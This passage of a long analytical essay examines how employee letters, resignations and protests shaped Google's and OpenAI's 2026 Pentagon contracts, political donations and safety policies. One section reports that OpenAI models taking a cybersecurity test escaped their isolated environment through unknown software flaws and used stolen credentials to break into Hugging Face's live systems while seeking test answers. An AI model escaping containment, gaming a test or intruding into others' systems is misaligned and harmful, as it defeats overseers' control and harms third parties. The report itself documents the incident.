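The lawyers had not seen the full contract, so their conclusions should be treated with some caution. Lawfare pointed out that many of the Pentagon's AI deals seem to use a special type of agreement that falls outside the standard federal purchasing rules. Those rules provide default clauses and a procedure for disputes. Without them, a supplier has only the protections it negotiated. Outsiders therefore can't tell how enforceable a red line is unless they know which type of contract it is in.

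Google defended the deal openly. In a statement published by 9to5Google, it said it was proud to belong to "a broad consortium" of companies supporting national security, and that it remained committed to the consensus against domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the military. Miller (2026), in *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest*, named Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, as the executive who answered employees' concerns.

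A reasonable case for Google's position is that an elected government, unlike a software supplier, answers to courts and voters, so it may be the better judge of how its armed forces use lawful tools. In February 2026, Google also left a $100 million Pentagon competition to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. This suggests that ethical objections could still stop a project at Google when the product was plainly a weapon.

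### Alex Turner's attempt to stop the deal

The most detailed account of the opposition inside Google is Turner's *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, published in July 2026. It is one participant's view. Turner does not quote private conversations without permission, and he warns that readers can't verify his descriptions of those conversations.

Turner's campaign began in January, after federal officers killed at least two people in shootings he considered indefensible. He wanted Google to stop selling cloud services to the Department of Homeland Security, which employed the officers. Google had already ignored a large petition about this, and Turner doubted that it would care if 100 ordinary research engineers resigned, but he thought it might care if a few people it could not replace did. He settled on Dean, who was Google's 30th employee, helped lead the Gemini project and had publicly condemned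 one of the killings.

Turner wrote to Dean in February. Dean suggested emailing Pichai, Hassabis and Thomas Kurian, the head of Google's cloud business. None of them replied, but Dean agreed to have lunch with Turner a few weeks later.

Before that lunch, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a deadline to accept its terms. Turner was in Paris at a conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, a non-profit. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who chairs its steering committee, had campaigned against autonomous weapons for over a decade. Turner asked Yoshua Bengio, one of the field's most cited scientists, for a public statement, but Bengio's office declined without giving a reason.

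Russell was more encouraging. He agreed to seek a statement from the association, and on stage he called the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic an "extortion racket". But when Turner asked what Google and OpenAI should do, Russell said that taking the same stand seemed "up to them". The audience voted almost unanimously, by show of hands, for a statement supporting Anthropic's right to refuse. The association's leaders had promised to poll members but never did, and they issued no statement.

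*Why I Left Google DeepMind* lists the reasons that Mark Nitzberg, the association's interim director, gave Turner, including too little time to draft a statement, uncertainty about which principle to cite and doubts about joining an ongoing news story. Some of these are ordinary problems for a young organisation, and Russell had said on stage that the poll depended on having time. But the reasons explain missing a deadline two days away better than they explain the association's silence over the next two months, while Google was still negotiating.

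Turner posted in a DeepMind discussion channel, urging Google to stand with Anthropic. More than 125 colleagues responded with a heart, and he privately invited them to sign a petition to Dean. About 250 people signed within a day or two. According to *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, the petition asked Dean to do "everything in your power" to stop a deal that crossed the signers' red lines. Turner later regretted that its surveillance demand covered only Americans, because he had given ground before any negotiation began.

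In March Dean signed a court brief supporting Anthropic, as did 18 people from DeepMind, eight of whom Turner had recruited. The brief seems to have had some effect. The New York Times reported that month that it had added to the worries of Pentagon officials, who were already hesitant to rely on Google because it had abandoned Maven. Turner reasonably claims a small share of the credit for this hesitation, which did not last.

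He also wrote a 25-page contract proposal, later published as *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*. It prohibited AI targeting without human control and the indiscriminate profiling of people, but allowed uses such as missile defence. A seven-seat review body, with two seats reserved for the cloud business, would advise on contracts and could delay a contract by at most ten days. Managers could overrule the body, but an annual report to all AI staff would make the disagreement common knowledge. Turner also included a clause he expected to trade away, which let the body appeal to the board of Google's parent company, Alphabet.

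At lunch on 17 March, Turner proposed that Dean lead the review body, but Dean did not take up the idea. Turner says almost nothing else about the conversation. On 1 April he messaged Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate the proposal. They passed him to more junior colleagues, who liked the proposal but said an answer would take months. The senior staff never sent him an assessment. Other senior managers had assured him throughout March that Google would not sign an any-lawful-use deal. At 11:45 one night, he learned from a group chat that Google had signed one.

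Turner thinks the campaign failed because the people with leverage did not use it. He believes Dean could have stopped the deal by threatening to resign, and infers from the contract's lack of binding limits that Dean made no such threat. This inference is fairly weak. Dean might have made the threat privately and failed, or might have judged that he could do more by staying. Turner accepts that the Pentagon would have rejected his proposal, so a successful threat would probably have left Google with no contract rather than a better one.

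His account is much stronger on how the company handled objections. He had an expert-reviewed alternative, and DeepMind's chief executive had asked for it to be evaluated, but he still could not get an answer before Google signed. This may be partly because no one in the chain had to give him one.

### The people who left

Turner left on 9 June. He had declined an approach from OpenAI's safety team and was unemployed when he published his essay, so his resignation was a costly signal. René Mayrhofer, a director of security for Android, Google's mobile operating system, resigned the same month. The headline of Collins (2026), *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*, comes from Mayrhofer's explanation. In July, Turner knew of nobody else who had left over the deal.

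Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at DeepMind in London, resigned in October. She had joined in 2023 and worked on using AI to route electricity more efficiently. The day after news of the Pentagon contract, she stopped work and took sick leave and holiday. The contract was one of several reasons she resigned. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reported that she also objected to Google's work for Israel's military, and that she called the race to deploy AI agents "a terrible idea" in her resignation letter. *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (EconoTimes, 2026) cited a BBC report that other staff had left or were preparing to leave, but there was no sign that Google had changed the contract in response.

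Dean left in August with three colleagues to found a start-up. He said that Pichai had tried over several meetings to keep them, but that they wanted the fun and freedom of a new company. No public evidence connects his departure to the Pentagon deal. Turner acknowledges this but still credits Dean with honouring the 2018 pledge, which is generous given the reason Dean gave for leaving. Pichai's efforts support Turner's belief that Google badly wanted to keep Dean, but they don't show whether it would have given up the Pentagon deal to do so.

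### Which explanations fit the dates?

People inside and outside Google have offered at least six explanations for the different outcomes: rivals had already signed, the Pentagon had punished Anthropic, layoffs had weakened staff, Google had closed internal channels, it had kept the negotiations secret, and the politics had changed. Two dates help to sort these explanations. Google removed its weapons ban in February 2025, and on 26 February 2026 Turner told colleagues that the press had described Google as close to a classified any-lawful-use deal.

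| Change | Before Google removed its weapons ban? | Before reports that a deal was close? |
|---|---|---|
| Google started closing internal channels | Yes | Yes |
| Technology companies laid off staff | Yes | Yes |
| The Pentagon required any-lawful-use terms | No | Yes |
| The Pentagon punished Anthropic | No | Only a threat |
| OpenAI and xAI signed classified deals | No | No |

I would put most weight on a change in what Google's management wanted. By the time Google removed the ban in 2025, its managers had decided that they wanted to be free to do this kind of work, and they had kept their military customers despite the 2024 letter from DeepMind staff. The pressures of 2026 came too late to explain that decision. Management's change of mind doesn't explain, however, why employees couldn't reverse the decision as they had in 2018.

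Competition explains less than it first appears to. Google was reportedly close to a deal before OpenAI announced its own, and it had already accepted "all lawful purposes" for unclassified military work. Rivals' contracts gave managers a good argument for finishing what they had started. Pi and colleagues list the availability of alternatives among the factors that shape such disputes, and by May the Pentagon had so many suppliers that it would have lost little if Google had refused. But the Pentagon could also find other contractors for Maven in 2018, when Google's staff won.

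The punishment of Anthropic made refusal look dangerous, and it may well have persuaded any undecided executive not to refuse. It doesn't explain the terms Google accepted as well. OpenAI negotiated under the same threat and says it kept "full discretion" over its safety mechanisms (Axios, *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*, 2026), whereas Google agreed to adjust its own on request. If both descriptions are accurate, Google had room to ask for more than it got.

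Politics clearly mattered, because in 2026 the Pentagon was demanding terms that left suppliers little say. Yet Google withdrew from the drone competition under the same administration. It did so before the Pentagon carried out its threat against Anthropic, and the $100 million involved is a small sum for Google, so the withdrawal shows only that Google could still refuse some military work without great loss.

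Secrecy affected the timing of the protest. In 2018 employees were opposing a contract that would soon expire. The large 2026 letter arrived on the day the deal became public. By then Google could concede only by backing out of an agreement with a customer that had just punished another supplier. Secrecy can't be the whole explanation, though, because 250 employees had objected two months earlier.

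The effects of layoffs and closed channels are the hardest to separate. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, told Fortune that both had weakened staff. After Maven, she said, Google shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. It also dismissed employees after sit-ins in 2024. Turner's petition suggests that organisers could still reach AI researchers quickly, but the DeepMind researcher who spoke to Fortune said that some colleagues had never heard of the April letter. Fear of losing their jobs can't have deterred those people from signing it. Nobody has published a count of how many employees were unaware of the letter and how many were afraid to sign it, so either could explain the small number of signatures.

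The employees' victory in 2018 may also have made a second one harder. Pentagon officials remembered Maven and worried that Google would pull out of a contract again, so if Google wanted their business, it had to convince them that its employees could no longer make it do so.

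## What did the 2026 letters by staff of rival AI companies achieve?

Google's employees had protested alone over Project Maven, but in 2026 people at competing companies signed two letters together. In February, signers asked Google and OpenAI to join Anthropic in refusing certain military terms. In July, signers asked the US government to help prepare ways of slowing AI development. OpenAI took a Pentagon contract while people were still signing the first letter, then tightened the contract's surveillance terms three days later. More people signed the second letter, including several executives, which makes it harder to say whom the signers were pressing.

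### What the Pentagon wanted from Anthropic

The Pentagon insisted that Anthropic allow "all lawful use" of its Claude models. According to Nolan (2026), in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*, Anthropic wanted two exceptions, mass surveillance of people in the United States and autonomous weapons, which became known as its red lines.

A promise to obey the law would not have settled the first point, because US agencies can legally buy phone location records and similar data. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*, cited an Atlantic report that one of the main obstacles to an agreement was Anthropic's wish to restrict analysis of such data.

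The Pentagon could threaten to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs, or to label Anthropic a supply chain risk. Signatories of the February letter accused the department of considering using the Act, according to mr-branding's *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026). The supply chain label is meant to stop adversaries from sabotaging military systems, and the government had previously applied it only to foreign companies.

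The talks collapsed on Friday 27 February. The administration cancelled Anthropic's government contracts and announced that it would apply the label. A few hours later OpenAI announced its own Pentagon contract, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had supported Anthropic's position earlier that week.

### How "We Will Not Be Divided" was meant to work

The letter asked the leaders of Google and OpenAI to refuse the Pentagon's terms together. According to a passage quoted in Reece (2026), it was meant to create "shared understanding and solidarity" so that the Pentagon could no longer play the companies off against each other. The organisers told Axios that they had no ties to any AI company or political group.

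On the evening of Thursday 26 February the letter had just over 200 signatures, more than 160 from Google and more than 40 from OpenAI. By Saturday it had 573 from Google and 93 from OpenAI, and by 10 March nearly 900 in total. OpenAI's managers therefore committed themselves when the letter was new and probably had only a few hundred signatures. Many of the later signers were objecting to a contract that already existed.

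The main demand was not met. OpenAI signed a deal within about a day of that first count, and Google signed its own in April. One weakness was that employees learned where their counterparts stood, but executives did the negotiating. A Google executive who read the letter could see that dozens of OpenAI employees objected to the Pentagon's terms, but this did not assure the executive that Altman would refuse them. The executives would have needed a commitment from each other to stop fearing that they would be undercut, and employees could not give one on their behalf.

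Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, made a similar complaint in *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026). He said the companies could have "closed ranks" but had let the administration treat them as market competitors. That criticism assumes that executives at OpenAI and Google wanted the same limits as Anthropic and lacked only the nerve or the coordination to insist on them. Altman said he shared both of Anthropic's worries, but he disagreed about how to deal with them.

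### OpenAI's contract and the weekend that followed

The contract allowed the Pentagon to use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes". OpenAI said it had protected the same two red lines in other ways. The contract cited existing laws and Pentagon policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons. OpenAI would also build a classifier, a program that checks each request and blocks those that cross a red line. It might also train the models to resist such requests.

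Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, argued that writing today's rules into the contract would protect the company if the rules later changed. Charlie Bullock, the LawAI researcher who also examined Google's contract, thought this was partly right. The published text seemed to hold the Pentagon to current interpretations of surveillance law. But the Pentagon writes its own policies on autonomous weapons, and Bullock saw nothing in the text that would stop it from rewriting them.

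OpenAI also had a more general argument against relying on contract terms. Boaz Barak, who works on AI safety there, thought people at Anthropic had "unrealistic expectations for the contract stuff", because any supplier depends to some extent on how the Pentagon reads the words. A filter that the supplier controls avoids that problem, but it judges requests one at a time, and a request to sort some location data may look harmless even if it is part of a large surveillance programme.

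Some OpenAI employees criticised their employer under their own names. Leo Gao, an alignment researcher, called the additional restrictions "window dressing". Aidan McLaughlin, a research scientist, posted that he did not think the deal was worth it, and nearly 500,000 people viewed the post. Campaigners urged people to switch from ChatGPT to Claude, which became the most downloaded free app in Apple's App Store. Protesters chalked criticism on the pavement outside OpenAI's offices.

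Altman and his colleagues spent the weekend answering questions on X. Altman admitted that the deal was rushed and said he had wanted to calm a conflict that might end with the government seizing control of an AI company. He was also surprised that so many critics trusted unelected technology executives over officials who answer to Congress and voters. Mulligan conceded, "We can't protect against a government agency buying commercially available datasets".

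Altman went back to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's undersecretary for research and engineering, to rework OpenAI's contract. By Monday 2 March the two sides had agreed on new wording but not formally signed it, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal*. The new wording bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using OpenAI's system for domestic surveillance of Americans, and the ban covers "commercially acquired" personal information. The earlier text mentioned only "private information", so it would have left web browsing records and location data from brokers available.

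Altman added that the Pentagon had confirmed that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would not use OpenAI's services without a separate modification to this contract.

Bullock called the surveillance terms a significant improvement but pointed out that they did not deal with autonomous weapons. The word "intentionally" also leaves room for argument about surveillance that is a by-product of something else. Still, the contract changed in the direction the signers wanted, so this counts as a concession on one of their two demands, though it can't count as a durable one before March 2027.

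### Who moved OpenAI?

Staff, customers, journalists and lawyers all objected during the same three days, so the timing doesn't show how much each group influenced the outcome. The details of the outcome are slightly better evidence.

| Source of pressure | What it did | Trace in the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Signed the letter and criticised the deal publicly | Altman explained his mistake to employees before he posted the explanation publicly |
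| Customers | Downloaded Claude in unusual numbers | None in the wording, though they gave OpenAI a reason to hurry |
| Lawyers and other outside critics | Asked about purchased data | The new terms cover purchased data |

Outside critics probably deserve most of the credit for the amendment's content. It closed the gap they had pointed out to OpenAI's executives over the weekend, and Anthropic had fought over the same issue in its own negotiations.

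The argument that staff had influence rests on how hard Altman worked to keep their confidence. In the internal post he said the deal "just looked opportunistic and sloppy". Ainauten's *Altman told staff he tried to "save" Anthropic in Pentagon clash*, a summary of an Axios report, describes a series of Slack messages to employees between 24 February and 2 March in which he presented himself as a peacemaker. Kahn thought that some of the executives' public posts that weekend were also meant for their own employees. Altman would have had less reason to make these efforts if he had thought his staff had no leverage.

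The influence of customers is harder to assess. An app ranking shows how many people are installing Claude, not how many are cancelling ChatGPT, and the publicity would have attracted new users to Claude anyway. But a manager looking at the ranking on Sunday could not have known whether OpenAI was starting to lose a serious number of customers. At most, the letter can reasonably be called one of several pressures that together made OpenAI reopen a contract within three days of announcing it.

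The Pentagon's attitude also explains why the concession was limited to surveillance. A Pentagon official told Axios that the additional wording proved the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place". If the Pentagon didn't object to the wording, OpenAI could add it without risking the contract. OpenAI announced no stronger limits on weapons, which would have restricted what a military customer regards as its main business. Because the signers had cared about both red lines, this outcome fits the cost comparison better than the idea that enough signatures can win any demand.

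Some employees wanted more than new wording and asked OpenAI to let independent lawyers read the whole contract and report their analysis to concerned staff. OpenAI had said government rules prevented it from publishing the full text because the work was classified. Independent review would have given staff a way to check a promise they had helped to obtain, which neither the letter nor the amendment provided.

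### A resignation and a court brief

At least one senior OpenAI employee resigned over the contract. Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led the company's hardware and robotics work since November 2024, objected that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation "are lines that deserved more deliberation than they got". She was partly complaining about haste, which Altman had already admitted. She gave up a senior job to object, but one departure gave managers little reason to expect many more, and she did not lead the research on the language models that the Pentagon wanted.

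Anthropic filed two lawsuits against the supply-chain-risk label in March. Within hours, more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, signing in a personal capacity, submitted an amicus brief, a document in which people who are not parties to a case offer the court their views. They warned that punishing a leading American AI company would make the United States less competitive in AI and other fields.

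This argument was clever because it appealed to something the administration itself cared about. The signers were also unusually credible on the point. Their employers stood to gain customers if the government shut Anthropic out, so they had no obvious commercial motive for defending it. They could offer the court information and credibility, but they had no leverage over it, because a judge has to decide whether the label was lawful and, unlike an employer, doesn't need to keep engineers from resigning.

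Curi reported that Anthropic's own researchers later complicated the company's attempts to reach a deal with the Pentagon. The account gives few details, so it is weak evidence about any particular term. But it suggests that a company's public stand can limit what its executives can later concede, because employees who admired the stand will notice a retreat.

### The test that got out of the laboratory

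Events at OpenAI contributed to the second letter. On 21 July the company disclosed that two of its models, while taking a cybersecurity test, had broken out of an isolated test environment and gone looking for the answers. The models were the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased research system.

Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, described how models that OpenAI was testing used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the open internet. They then used stolen login details and further flaws to enter the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion itself and reported it to law enforcement. OpenAI did not connect the attack with its own testing until days later.

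OpenAI shut down and encrypted the research system and restricted researchers' access to it. Altman said the company had also paused its model training, and that this was the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally". Several outside safety experts thought the episode might have crossed the "critical" threshold in OpenAI's safety policy, at which the company had promised to stop development until it had better controls. OpenAI did not confirm whether the episode had crossed that threshold.

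"Pacing the Frontier" came out a week after OpenAI paused training, which was the most concrete slowdown of that summer. The letter therefore played no part in the pause, which was a response to an accident.

### A message the employers shared

The statement's only request was for the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Its signers were mainly worried about AI systems taking over AI research, which could make the technology improve faster than people can understand or control it.

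The list had 1,324 names by 2 August, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026). About 86% of them were there on the first day. The organisers had apparently collected most signatures before publishing anything, whereas "We Will Not Be Divided" grew in public from about 200 names to nearly 900. People who signed before publication did not have to worry about being one of only a few names on a public list.

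In February the signers addressed their own employers, who would have had to refuse a customer to agree. The July letter was addressed to the government, and the signers' employers largely supported it. Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated pause mechanism on 4 June, and its chief executive signed the July letter. According to Axios, Altman told reporters that he had discussed the need to pace development with White House officials and that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's language.

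Given Altman's remark, the statement is better evidence of what scientists and executives at rival companies could jointly support than of what staff would have demanded alone. If a company helps to word its employees' letter, it can probably accept the wording, so its agreement is not a concession to them.

The signers wanted different things, judging by their personal comments. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote on the statement's website that he wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily before the government became involved. Gao wrote that humanity had to slow the race to survive. But Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that many signers he had spoken to did not want a pause, only the option of one later.

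OpenAI did move towards Schulman's position. In September its chief global affairs officer promised to work with other leading companies on voluntary safety standards "with or without government support" (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). This was a statement of intent, so it doesn't yet meet the test for a concession, and Lehane did not attribute it to the letter.

A sceptic could say that the July letter suited the companies because they could present themselves as responsible while continuing at full speed until a government acted, and any eventual rule would bind their rivals too. A supporter would answer that only a rule binding every company solves the problem, since a company that slows down alone may lose its place to a less careful one. Both can be right. The companies' response when a government proposes a specific limit that would hurt their business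 will show whether they meant it.

### Opposition, and Washington's response

Four days before "Pacing the Frontier", 235 companies and organisations published a letter with a very different emphasis, defending open-weight models against possible restrictions. Microsoft led the effort, and the signers included Amazon, the Linux Foundation and Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI. They argued that closed models can also fail or suffer break-ins, and that outsiders may be unable to see it happen. If a few companies control the best models, they said, a failure at any one does more damage. They added that open models let many more researchers look for weaknesses and build safeguards.

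That letter and the later one are difficult to combine. A government can tell a handful of companies to slow down and can check their data centres, but it can't recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. OpenAI nevertheless signed the open-weight letter after it appeared, and Lehane tried to reconcile the two positions. He argued that safety rules should cover only the few companies building the most capable systems and should not become "open-weights policy by another name". This works as long as open models stay well behind the best closed ones, but Lehane himself expected them to approach that summer's frontier.

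Other objections were economic and strategic. Axios reported that roughly 40% of the US stock market depended on expectations about AI, so a slowdown could hurt many people uninvolved in the debate. Companies and officials also feared that China would catch up if the United States slowed alone. The signers had tried to meet this objection by asking for an international effort, which is much harder to achieve.

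The administration was already willing to intervene. In the two months before the letter, it had used export controls to force Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks, and it had made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. It made these decisions model by model, with few published rules. By early October, OpenAI had signed an accord with President Trump, and Lehane had described several serious safety proposals taking shape in Congress. The accord and the domestic proposals fall well short of the international effort the signers requested.

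### Greg Brockman's second donation

OpenAI's politics were a more obvious target for employees. Its president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million in 2025 to Leading the Future, a super PAC that supports pro-AI candidates for Congress. A super PAC is a political fund that may spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Brockman called the donation personal, but some employees saw it as an attempt by OpenAI's leaders to block regulation.

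Stan (2026) reported in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* that Leading the Future had said in February 2026 that the couple's second $25 million would arrive by the end of March, but it did not arrive by then or in the following three months. On 1 June, OpenAI published *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), which said that no outside political group represented its views and that the company itself had never donated to a super PAC. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, gave employees a preview of the statement that day, according to Lovely (2026) in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*.

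Ten days later, Brockman told staff on Slack that he felt terrible the group had become "so much of a distraction for people here" and that he had "no plans to donate more at this time". The public learned of the decision only when The New York Times obtained the message and reported it on 30 September.

This is some of the most direct evidence in any of the 2026 cases. Brockman said in a private message that the effect on staff concerned him, months before he could have expected any public credit for it. The message isn't conclusive, since someone writing to unhappy colleagues has a reason to emphasise their feelings. In May he had also said he disagreed with some of the group's spending, and the payment was more than two months late by the time he wrote. Criticism may already have made him hesitate in the spring, or he may have had other doubts. The Guardrails Alliance, a rival super PAC,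 credited pressure from inside and outside OpenAI, but it had an interest in presenting the decision as a victory.

The money mattered to Leading the Future, though the group could manage without it. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) put its reserves in July at $31 million, so the donation Brockman withheld would have increased them by about 80%. Stan reported that some OpenAI employees promised the Guardrails Alliance a combined $200,000 or slightly more in the same month, less than 1% of Brockman's withheld donation. In money terms, persuading one rich executive not to give helped the employees' cause far more than their own donations.

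The phrase "at this time" leaves Brockman free to donate later, and the decision is less than a year old.

### Did researchers change OpenAI's position on regulation?

The researchers' claim to have helped turn OpenAI towards supporting state regulation is a larger one, and harder to test. By September OpenAI had backed safety legislation in California, New York and Illinois, as well as independent audits in a Massachusetts bill. On 9 September it endorsed four more California bills:

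- SB 813, on designating independent organisations to assess AI risks
- AB 1405, on standards for AI auditors
- SB 1119, on protecting children and teenagers who use companion chatbots
- AB 1864, on screening orders for synthetic genes

Lehane acknowledged that OpenAI had not previously endorsed some of these bills and attributed the change to a recent jump in AI capabilities. The company's spokesperson gave Curi much the same explanation.

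That explanation fits some of the bills better than others. Better models make auditing and gene screening more urgent, but they have much less to do with children's use of chatbots. Public anger about harm to young users is a more plausible reason for a company to support SB 1119, and it would apply even if no researcher had complained. OpenAI also endorsed all four bills only after the legislature had passed them. Its support could still influence whether the governor signed them, but it would have helped most before they passed.

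The company's account and the researchers' account also conflict less than they seem to. Executives learn what a new model can do from the researchers who test it. Lehane relied on an essay by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that called for "extreme caution" about machine intelligence. Pachocki had signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July. If scientists persuaded executives that the risks had grown, then both the technology and the researchers changed the policy. The evidence doesn't show that the executives acted because they feared resignations.

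Officials in Washington had noticed the researchers too, and some resented them. A person close to the administration told Curi that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI, which no longer led on policy. Other policymakers complained that AI companies opposed and supported the same proposal at different times. These complaints are some evidence of influence, because the people making them had no wish to flatter the researchers. But officials frustrated with a company may find it convenient to blame its staff. A White House official also disagreed, calling OpenAI an incredible partner.

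OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October makes it harder to believe that researchers were running the company. Even so, a negotiator who suspects employees may overturn a deal has a reason to ask for their views before agreeing to it. The same suspicion can also lead a government to buy from a company whose staff protest less.

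## Do resignations and public warnings change what AI companies do?

Researchers who resign in protest rarely reverse the decision they object to. Caitlin Kalinowski left OpenAI over a Pentagon contract it had already signed, and Alex Turner and Sofia Liguori left Google over another, but neither company gave up its contract. The clearest success came on a much smaller issue in May 2024, when OpenAI abandoned the agreements it had used to stop former employees from criticising it. That same month, it dissolved the safety team whose co-leader had just resigned in protest.

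### OpenAI's exit agreements

Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, led its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI created the team in July 2023 and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. Both men left in mid-May 2024. On 17 May, Leike wrote on X that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He wanted OpenAI to put safety first and spend far more of its effort preparing for the next generations of models.

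OpenAI broke up Leike's team that week and reassigned its remaining members. Altman replied that Leike was right and the company had a lot more to do. On 28 May, OpenAI formed a safety committee that included Altman. He left it in September, when the company said the committee could delay model releases. Leike's criticism may have contributed to the decision to form the committee, but OpenAI also had another reason to review its safety procedures because it had just begun training its next major model.

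The exit agreements became public on the same day as Leike's criticism, when Kelsey Piper described them in Vox. OpenAI paid employees partly in units that entitled them to a share of future profits. Under the company's paperwork, departing employees had to sign a release within 60 days or risk losing even their vested units, which they had already worked long enough to earn. The release contained a non-disparagement clause, a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, and it also forbade them to mention that promise. People who signed therefore couldn't explain their silence or warn former colleagues about the terms.

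Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, refused to sign an exit agreement when he left in 2024. He said the equity he expected to lose made up about 85% of his family's net worth. He eventually kept the equity, according to *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？*, a summary by the Chinese newsletter 不懂经 (2026) of New York Magazine's interviews with eight former AI company staff.

Altman responded on 18 May that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the provision that allowed it to. Vox then published company documents that contained the provision, some of them with his signature. Within a week of the first article, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity and released them from the non-disparagement clause, unless the company had also agreed not to disparage them.

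This demand was much easier to grant than Leike's. If OpenAI had never taken anyone's equity, it lost almost nothing by giving up the threat, whereas refusing would have alarmed every current employee who expected to leave with vested units. Former employees could also check the result, because each knew whether they had received a release. Leike wanted computing power and management attention, which OpenAI also needed for its products, and outsiders couldn't see how it divided them.

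Staff pressure only partly explains OpenAI's reversals. Piper's reporting made the agreements public, and OpenAI's lawyers may have doubted that a court would enforce them. Even after the first reversal, employees could sell their units only at sales that OpenAI organised, and Jacob Hilton, a former researcher, pointed out that the company could still exclude its critics from those sales. He asked for a legally enforceable promise of equal access.

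### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, Hilton, Kokotajlo and 11 others published the open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven of the 13 signatories were current or former employees of OpenAI, and the other two were current or former employees of Google DeepMind. All four who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously, and Neel Nanda of DeepMind was the only current employee of either company to give his name. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, three of the field's best-known scientists, endorsed the letter.

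The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems but have little obligation to share it. Ordinary whistleblower protections didn't solve this, because they mostly cover illegal conduct, and many of the risks were not yet regulated. The letter asked companies to accept four principles:

1. They would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested pay.
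2. They would set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. They would let current and former employees raise concerns publicly, as long as they protected trade secrets.
4. They would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

OpenAI had largely conceded the first principle, on non-disparagement agreements, before the letter appeared. Anthropic followed in October 2024, promising in its safety policy that non-disparagement clauses would not stop people from raising safety concerns. On the second principle, anonymous reporting, OpenAI said it already had an anonymous hotline, but a company hotline gives staff no direct route to a regulator or an independent body.

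OpenAI also published its policy on raising concerns. In the summer of 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, found that OpenAI was the only one of seven leading companies to have published its full whistleblowing policy. The letter was one of several pressures on OpenAI by then, including a July 2024 complaint from whistleblowers to the US securities regulator about the company's agreements.

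No frontier company publicly adopted the fourth principle in the months after the letter. Adopting it would have required managers to let employees decide when internal channels had failed and then release the company's secrets. A careless or vindictive employee could misuse that freedom, so even a company that welcomed criticism had a reason to refuse.

### Two resignations in February 2026

*AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) treated that month's departures from OpenAI and Anthropic as a single story, but the two best-known people who left had very different complaints.

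Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, resigned on 9 February. He wrote to colleagues that the world was in danger from "a whole series of interconnected crises unfolding in this very moment", of which AI was only one, and that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. NE Herald's *'World in peril'* (2026) reported that many commentators suspected compromises on safety, but Sharma didn't identify any, and he made no request that Anthropic could act on.

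Zoë Hitzig, an economist who had spent two years at OpenAI, resigned the day the company began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. She explained her decision in a New York Times essay, arguing that people had told the chatbot about their illnesses, relationships and beliefs, and that advertising would give OpenAI a reason to exploit this information. OpenAI had promised that advertisements would not influence ChatGPT's answers and that advertisers would not see conversations. Hitzig expected the first advertisements to respect those promises but doubted that later ones would.

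Her essay also proposed alternatives, such as using revenue from business customers to fund free access, or giving an independent body binding power over how the company used people's data. These were specific enough for OpenAI to adopt, but they would have required it to give up revenue or control. She published them only after the test had begun, and there is no public sign that they changed OpenAI's plans.

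### Jacob Coxon and the colleagues who agreed with him

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of data. In a series of posts on X, he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reported that Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake, while Anthropic's staff had but were determined to build superintelligence first because they trusted nobody else to act responsibly.

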